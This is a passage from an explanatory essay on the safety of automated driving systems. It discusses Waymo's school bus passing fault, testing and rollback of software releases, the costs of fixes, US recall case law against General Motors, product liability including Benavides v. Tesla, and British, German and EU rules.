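| Dangerously late braking at an emergency scene | 1 in 40 | 1,200 | 3 weeks |

Counting near misses is a much faster way to test a fix than counting injuries, but a fix might reduce near misses without reducing injuries. For example, a car that brakes earlier for every fire engine it detects would have fewer near misses, but it would still hit the ones it fails to detect.

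### Catching a bad release

*Regression testing* means running stored scenarios on each new release to find what no longer works. A release can score higher overall and still introduce new failures. If the old release passes 99,900 of 100,000 scenarios and the new one passes 99,920, the new one may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40. Engineers have to check those 40 one by one, since some will be harmless differences of a few centimetres and one may be a dangerous error near a school bus.

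The school bus fault would have been hard to catch this way. The courtesy feature would have passed tests with the old predictions, and the new predictions may well have been more accurate on average. Only a scenario that combined the new predictions with a stopped school bus could have revealed the problem.

Developers can also run new software in "shadow mode", where it receives the car's sensor data and makes decisions while the old software drives. Engineers could then have found every real school bus at which the new release decided to move and the old one waited. Shadow mode can't show what would have happened next, but it could still have revealed this fault, because the decision to move was itself the failure.

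In a *staged release*, the company installs the software on a few cars and watches them before adding more. This catches common faults quickly but misses most rare ones. Waymo took about four weeks to deploy the August release widely. Later, when the release was in wide use, the defect led to 12 citations in seven weeks. At that rate, if a tenth of the fleet had the software during the first four weeks, there was about an even chance of no citations in that time.

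Staging also slows a repair. Waymo took 12 days to install its hotfix, and the last citation it linked to the defect came on November 14, three days before the installation was complete. The delay may still have been sensible, because if the hotfix had made cars stall in traffic, Waymo would have wanted to discover that on a few dozen cars rather than 3,067.

A *rollback* puts the previous release back on the cars. It is the fastest remedy when a release introduces a fault, because the old software already exists and has been used on the road. But it brings back every failure that the new release had fixed. When Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, the fleet had been using the August release for weeks, and maps and other tools may have changed to suit it. Atlanta's cases from May onwards suggest that the older software sometimes passed buses too. A rollback might have lowered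 the rate of violations while engineers worked on the hotfix, but probably not to zero.

### What a fix costs

Most of the engineering cost of a software fix doesn't depend on the number of cars. Suppose 20 engineers, each costing $500,000 a year, spend six months fixing the school bus failure, for a total of $5 million. Without the fix, the fleet would pass 50 stopped buses a year. If one pass in 500 injures a child, and such an injury counts as $5 million of harm, the expected harm is $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million over three years. The maker would owe no fix under the Hand formula, and would narrowly avoid owing one under the British test with k set at 3. With ten times as many cars, the harm over three years would be $15 million, and the fix would still cost $5 million.

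Many people would reject the answer for the small fleet, which depends heavily on a guess about how often a pass injures a child. In any case, a company that plans to expand should use the fleet size it expects to reach, so robotaxi companies have a stronger duty to fix known failures than their present size suggests.

A fix can also make the cars slower. Waymo added its courtesy feature because a robotaxi that sits in front of a bus is a nuisance. Suppose the cars meet 500 school buses a week with active signals and 20 times as many with their signals off, and that after the repair they wait 30 seconds at one in ten of the buses with signals off. That makes 1,000 needless waits a week. If each wait delays three people whose time is worth $30 an hour, the weekly cost is $750. Passing one active bus a week costs $10,000 in expected harm on the same assumptions as before, so the cars should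 wait.

Waiting does far more harm if the car is blocking an ambulance, as one did after a shooting in Austin in March 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an officer got into the car and moved it to a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas advocacy group, noted that police had no way to do this four years earlier. Letting police move the cars reduces the harm from making them more cautious, but only after an officer arrives.

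Remote workers also cost money, and they make mistakes. If a worker wrongly clears one active bus in 100, a fleet that asks about all 500 each week will pass five a week, which is worse than the original fault. If it asks only about the 20 it is unsure of, it will pass one every five weeks. The company could require a second worker to confirm every "No". This would make errors very rare if the two workers judged independently, but both may be looking at the same unclear picture. The car would also have to wait longer for an answer.

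### What a failed fix changes

The Austin school district's lawyer demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. As worded, this would have taken the cars off the road across the city for about eight hours of every school day, a much heavier burden than avoiding the streets around schools.

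Suppose the cars drive 100,000 miles a week in those hours, with 0.4 injury crashes per million miles against 2.0 for the human drivers who would replace them. Stopping the cars would then cause 0.16 extra injury crashes a week. If the cars pass one bus a week and one pass in 500 injures a child, stopping them would also prevent 0.002 child injuries a week. It would reduce injuries overall only if at least about one pass in six injured somebody. For the harms to balance at the assumed rate, an injured child would have to count 80 times as much as one of the extra injury crashes, though someone might reasonably give the child some extra weight.

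A failed fix doesn't reverse this comparison, because a longer repair increases both numbers together. But it does strengthen the case for narrower limits that take effort to set up. Sending live bus locations to the cars' route planner might take a month of work, which would be pointless if the fault will disappear in two weeks but worthwhile if it lasts most of a school year. Waymo should at least have tried something like this when its cars were still passing buses in December.

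A failed fix also makes the maker's next assurance less credible. In November Waymo had some reason to rely on its own validation, because its engineers had found a specific cause and written a fix for it. By January it had less reason to, and a regulator could fairly have asked for a set number of failure-free encounters with buses before letting the cars drive near them without restrictions.

The repeated failures are weaker evidence that eliminating a known failure is unrealistic. If Waymo's account of its citations is right, its cars went from about one illegal pass a week in Austin to none in recorded traffic within roughly six months of the first known event. That is too slow for anyone who expected the first update to work, but it suggests that persistent engineering can nearly eliminate this failure. No maker can provide the guarantee that the district wanted. Even after 20 weeks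 with no recorded passes, the true rate in Austin could be as high as one every seven weeks. A regulator can instead ask for an acceptably low rate and enough encounters to demonstrate it.

NHTSA also has to decide which incidents to count. It may find that most of the later ones had nothing to do with the fault in the August release. Waymo could then truthfully say that it had fixed the defect that prompted the recall, even though children getting off a bus had been in much the same danger as before. A regulator that wants to know whether the children are safer should count every illegal pass, whether the mistake came from the prediction software, the cameras or a worker in Michigan.

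## What the law requires

Whether Waymo must fix every kind of illegal school bus pass, or only the kind that one faulty release produced, depends partly on what American law means by a defect. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the basis of US recall law, defines the word circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". A manufacturer must act on a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. Judges worked out how many failures trigger this duty and how dangerous they must be, mostly in cases against General Motors (GM) in the 1970s.

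### How many failures make a defect

GM had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional type of wheel that sometimes broke. It blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with campers. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit had to decide which of the broken wheels counted as evidence of a defect.

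The trial judge had counted every broken wheel, whatever the cause. GM wanted to count only wheels that broke on trucks loaded within its limits. The appeals court rejected both definitions. It held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes any misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from age and wear don't count, and neither do those the maker can show resulted from gross misuse. The court sent the case back for a trial on how badly owners had overloaded their trucks.

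GM's lawyer conceded that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Tesla is in a similar position with drivers who stop watching the road, because the NTSB told the company in 2017 that its check on their attention was poor.

A significant number of failures can be a tiny share of the parts in use. In *Wheels*, 160 owners reported 436 failures, and a statistician projected that a fuller survey would have found 1,503. GM had fitted about 810,000 of the wheels, so even the projected total was fewer than one in 500, but the court thought the evidence clearly showed a significant number of failures. The government also didn't have to explain why the wheels broke. That matters for driving systems because engineers often can't trace an error in a learned model to a particular cause.

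In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that a more than trivial number of failures creates a presumption that the whole class of vehicles is defective, but that the maker may rebut it. The government claimed that the brakes in GM's cars locked too early, and GM won. On appeal, the judges accepted that the failure rate of similar cars could be relevant.

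It is unclear whether a robotaxi's peers would be human drivers or other robotaxis. If they are human drivers, Waymo could argue that people pass stopped school buses too. If they are other robotaxis, evidence that a rival's vehicles reliably stop would count against Waymo. In either case, the comparison is about how vehicles behave around school buses, so Waymo's overall crash record would not affect it.

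### When a few injuries are too many

The D.C. Circuit set a low bar for unreasonable risk in two 1977 decisions. One of them, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, known as *Pitman Arms*, concerned a steering part that could snap in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM had sold six times as many replacements for these cars as for those of adjacent years. Its expert predicted that failures in the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause two more injuries, with less than a 1% chance of a death. GM also argued that the part broke mainly at parking speeds. The court held that the government should have won without a trial, because drivers lost control of the car when the part failed.

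*United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1977), or *Carburetors*, concerned a badly fitted plug that could come loose and spill fuel onto the engine. GM had records of 665 fires but predicted no more than three further injuries, because few of the cars were still in use. The court said that for a defect this dangerous, even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was "unreasonably large". Luck and quick reactions had prevented many serious injuries, and the court saw no reason to count on them in future. About seven years earlier, NHTSA had decided not to act because GM had forecast that failures would become much rarer, but the forecast had proved wrong.

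This reasoning applies easily to Waymo's cars driving in closed freeway lanes. A car driving among road workers is at least as obvious a danger as an engine fire, so the lack of injuries probably would not have justified a refusal by Waymo to file a recall.

But the court ordered GM only to notify the owners. Congress had amended the Act in 1974 to require free repairs, but the amendment didn't apply to these cars. Judges might tolerate a little more risk if the remedy were a year of engineering instead of a letter. Under *Wheels*, "unreasonable" calls for a commonsense balance between safety and cost, and makers need not build parts that never fail.

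Judge Harold Leventhal, who wrote *Wheels*, partly dissented in *Pitman Arms*. He thought isolated flaws, or "lemons", were part of the ordinary danger of driving, and that eliminating them all would make cars too expensive. But if a vital part had a systematic defect, he would presume the risk unreasonable and let the maker try to prove otherwise.

Leventhal's distinction is close to the one between scattered crashes and a known failure. It matters greatly for driving systems because a software fault is usually present in every car that runs the release. Leventhal also objected that GM relied on a lack of complaints when it could have asked dealers and customers what had happened. To rebut his presumption, a maker would need good data, so one that avoided looking for failures would have trouble doing so.

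### NHTSA's guidance on automated driving

In a September 2016 bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply these cases to automated technologies, including fully self-driving vehicles. If a hazard is serious, the agency would give less weight to its rarity. If engineers know the cause of a hazard in software, a defect exists even if the software has never failed on the road. A system that lets drivers give up control may also pose an unreasonable risk if it does not adequately account for foreseeable inattention. NHTSA published the bulletin 16 months before the Culver City crash, so Tesla had notice from its regulator as well as from the NTSB.

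Under the rule about known causes, a maker that discovers in simulation that its cars lose track of a traffic officer already has a defect if the danger is serious enough, and shouldn't wait for a crash before acting. Because this duty depends on knowledge, it also favours companies that don't look for defects. NHTSA tries to counter this by saying that makers have a continuing obligation to look for safety problems, but it can seldom prove that a company didn't look hard enough.

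The bulletin has no legal force, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The bulletin also cites Leventhal's passage on systematic defects as if the court had adopted it, but the passage comes from his dissent.

### Whether overall benefits are a defence

Koopman and Widen argue that recall law deals with particular features, not the whole vehicle. Regulators ask whether the maker could or should have reduced a specific risk, and a low overall rate of harm doesn't settle that question. The GM cases support this argument. The court in *Pitman Arms* didn't consider whether a 1959 Cadillac with a weak steering part was safer than other cars of its age.

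The Takata airbag recall is a harder test because the defective part was itself a safety device. Some Takata inflators could burst and throw metal fragments at occupants. Airbags save so many lives that the recalled ones had probably saved more people than they killed, but carmakers still had to replace tens of millions of them. A maker of driving systems is therefore unlikely to be treated more leniently just because its product also prevents crashes.

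A driving system's safety benefits can still affect what its maker has to do. A proposed fix may cause other crashes, and an agency with limited staff can choose which defects to pursue. Above all, a recall doesn't usually take vehicles off the road, as was the case with Waymo's cars.

Congress made an exception for rental cars in 2015, when it barred companies with fleets of 35 or more from renting out a recalled car until it is fixed. If no fix is available, the company may rent the car out after taking any interim steps that the manufacturer says will remove the danger. Congress had ordinary rental cars in mind, but the same rule would make sense for robotaxis, and it resembles California's decision to let Waymo keep operating off freeways.

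Overall benefits are therefore no defence against a finding that a defect exists, but such a finding doesn't necessarily mean the fleet must stop. Makers of driving systems have so far filed recalls instead of fighting NHTSA in court, so no appeals court has applied the GM cases to a driving system.

### Design defects in product liability

A person hurt by a driving system can sue its maker under product liability law, which varies by state. In many states, the injured person has to describe a *reasonable alternative design*, a feasible change that would have reduced the danger and without which the product was not reasonably safe. Courts usually weigh the costs and benefits of the change, much as in the Hand formula.

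Like the middle position, this test compares the product with an improved version of itself. The maker of the invented system therefore couldn't win by proving that its cars crash 80% less often than human drivers, but it could win by proving that the proposed change would have prevented no more harm than it caused elsewhere, for example through needless braking.

A known failure makes an injured person's case easier to prove. She can point to a rival's car that handles the same scene, or to an earlier release of the maker's own software that did. Federal courts don't let a jury treat a repair made after a crash as proof that the product was defective, since that would discourage repairs. But the rule doesn't cover a fix written before the crash, so if engineers finished one in March and the maker hadn't installed it by the time of a crash in May, the jury can hear about it.

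Other states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This *consumer expectations test* suits a simple failure, because most people expect a car that drives itself to avoid a parked fire engine. It is less suitable for deciding how many false alarms a sensor should produce, since ordinary consumers have no view on that. A maker's advertising can raise expectations, and a product name such as Autopilot may too. Courts generally let bystanders sue as well as consumers, such as a firefighter hit by the car.

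California allows an injured person to use either test. Once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps her considerably when the maker holds the software, the logs and the estimates of what a fix would cost.

### Judging the fleet or judging the driver

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, makes the best legal argument for judging a driving system by its overall performance. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), he points out that one system drives every car in a fleet, so a court that decided whether the system drove reasonably in one crash would in effect be judging the design of them all. He concludes that the sensible evidence is how the whole fleet performs, which the maker can measure by testing before release.

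No amount of testing can prevent every crash, so the maker must also warn buyers of the remaining risk. Geistfeld suggests it could do this by disclosing what it costs to insure the car. A maker that tested adequately and gave this warning would have met its duty for crashes that happen while the system is working as it should.

He would still hold the maker liable for programming errors, for hardware that breaks, for a design that isn't reasonably safe, and for protecting its customers at the expense of bystanders. These exceptions might cover most known failures. But it is hard to say whether a learned model that misjudges a school bus contains a programming error or is working as designed but not well enough. If courts chose the second description, the maker could rely on its test results until somebody proposed a better design. A warning to the buyer also doesn't protect a firefighter,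 who never receives it.

In 2023, Widen and Koopman proposed starting with the individual crash and making the manufacturer liable for any breach of the duty of care that a human driver would owe. In many states, anyone who breaks a traffic law without an excuse and hurts someone is automatically negligent. Widen and Koopman add that, for ordinary accidents, their approach would be cheaper than a product liability case, in which each side may need experts to analyze the software.

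Koopman applies the test to the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 after another car had struck her. He argues that the robotaxi should have been more cautious when it accelerated towards somebody in a crosswalk, and should not have moved with a person underneath it. A jury could judge both points without knowing how the software worked or how many miles the fleet had driven.

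The two proposals could lead to different results for the Waymo that moved off against an officer's stop signal. A person who did that would very likely be negligent, so Waymo would be too under Widen and Koopman's rule. Under Geistfeld's proposal, the result would depend on whether the lost instruction counted as a programming error and, if not, on how well Waymo had tested its system.

Widen and Koopman's rule is better for compensating people after crashes of this kind, because it is simple and treats the victim the same whoever was driving. But it is a poor guide to design. Suppose a robotaxi's lidar detects a pedestrian in total darkness, but the software ignores the reading. A careful human driver wouldn't have seen the pedestrian, so the car would meet the human standard, even though it would fail the alternative design test if using the reading was easy. Widen and Koopman don't propose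 to abolish product liability, so an injured person could use whichever claim fits the crash.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on a shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

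Tesla blamed McGee, saying that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had not properly warned them of its limits. According to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

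In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her saying the evidence at trial "more than supports" it.

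Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber, a business lobby, joined insurance and technology groups in filing a brief that objects that the verdict would expand product liability into a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The attorneys general of the same three states also want the court to throw out the judgment. If it won't, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

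The objection about non-standard features is generally serious, since a jury with hindsight can always think of another safeguard. It is less persuasive when applied to a limit on where Autopilot works. The NTSB had recommended such a limit in 2017, and that year GM began selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver's eyes.

The jury's verdict shows how product liability law can treat a crash with two causes. McGee's inattention reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but didn't excuse the company. The jury didn't have to decide whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. Its verdict sets no rule for other cases and didn't require Tesla to change anything.

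### British, German and European rules

European countries approve driving systems before they go on the road, so their lawmakers have to say in advance how safe a system must be.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and their use must make British roads safer overall. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers. But Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define safety or risk. The invented system might pass despite its failure at emergency scenes if the government measures safety as total harm, but it would fail if the government asks how a careful driver would behave at each kind of scene.

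The Act also requires a vehicle to drive legally, which means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". A good crash record can't satisfy this requirement, though it allows an occasional offence. Koopman and Widen note that before Parliament passed the Act, the UK's law reform commissions recommended that the rules avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups. If the safety principles adopt that recommendation, Britain will have something close to Koopman's thresholds.

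German rules contain both absolute and comparative safety standards without reconciling them. Nolte and colleagues found that some passages of the regulation on driverless vehicles forbid a vehicle from endangering life and limb at all, and require the authority to revoke a permit if it cannot rule out such danger. Other passages accept the general risk typical of local traffic, or call for tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. Read literally, the strict passages would ban every vehicle, which can't be what the government intended. An official who wanted to revoke a permit over a known failure could still cite them, and a maker that wanted to keep the permit could cite the others.

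The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles compare a system overall with a competent and careful driver, within the conditions the maker designed it for. They mention one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, about a third of the American rate. The rules also require the vehicle to obey traffic law and meet technical requirements for particular manoeuvres, so being safe on average isn't enough for approval.

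The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court may take a recall into account. The maker can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the maker's own software or a missing safety update caused it. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court can presume one, which the maker then has to rebut. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so an injured person can't win just by pointing to a later release.

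| Law | Overall average | Floor for particular situations | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recall law | No | Yes, for each safety defect | After release |
| US product liability | No | Yes, through the design that caused the injury | After an injury |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes | Partly, through traffic offences | Before and after release |
| German regulation | Yes | Yes, but inconsistently | Before and after release |
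| EU approval rules | Yes | Yes, through traffic law and technical requirements | Before and after release |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Yes, through the safety people may expect | After harm |

### How the law fits the three positions

The British, German and European approval rules give the most support to judging a system by its overall crash record. Under each, a good record is a condition of approval, but it is not a defence for everything the car does on the road. Geistfeld's proposal would come closest to making a good record a defence, though it keeps an exception for unreasonable designs.

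American recall law strongly supports Koopman's view that each serious failure counts separately, since a few expected injuries can be enough to require a recall. But the law seldom requires a maker to take its fleet off the road, and a maker can ask NHTSA for an exemption from a recall by showing that the defect is inconsequential to safety.

The middle position fits American law best. A risk must be unreasonable, any alternative design must be reasonable, and the vehicle usually stays on the road while the maker repairs it. The law differs from that position mainly in that judges in the 1970s gave cost very little weight once a defect could make a car catch fire or lose its steering. A maker that argued such a defect was too expensive to repair would probably lose.

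American federal law gives regulators little power to act before a driving system is released. In 2026, for example, NHTSA dealt with Waymo's failures through recalls. Early that year, a House subcommittee considered a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would require makers to prepare a safety case for their automated driving systems. NHTSA could examine the safety case before a failure appeared on the road, though this would help only if someone competent read it critically.

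State law fills part of the gap, as California's order did. Since July 2026, police in California have also been able to send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Police can use a notice to record an illegal pass that injured nobody, whereas a claim for damages requires an injury.

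Some harm is hard to prove in court even after it has happened. In the earlier example, robotaxis that delayed 500 ambulances by two minutes each could be expected to cause one death. If a patient died after one of these delays, the family would normally have to prove that the delay more likely than not caused the death. Since each delay added only a 1-in-500 chance of death, the family would probably lose.
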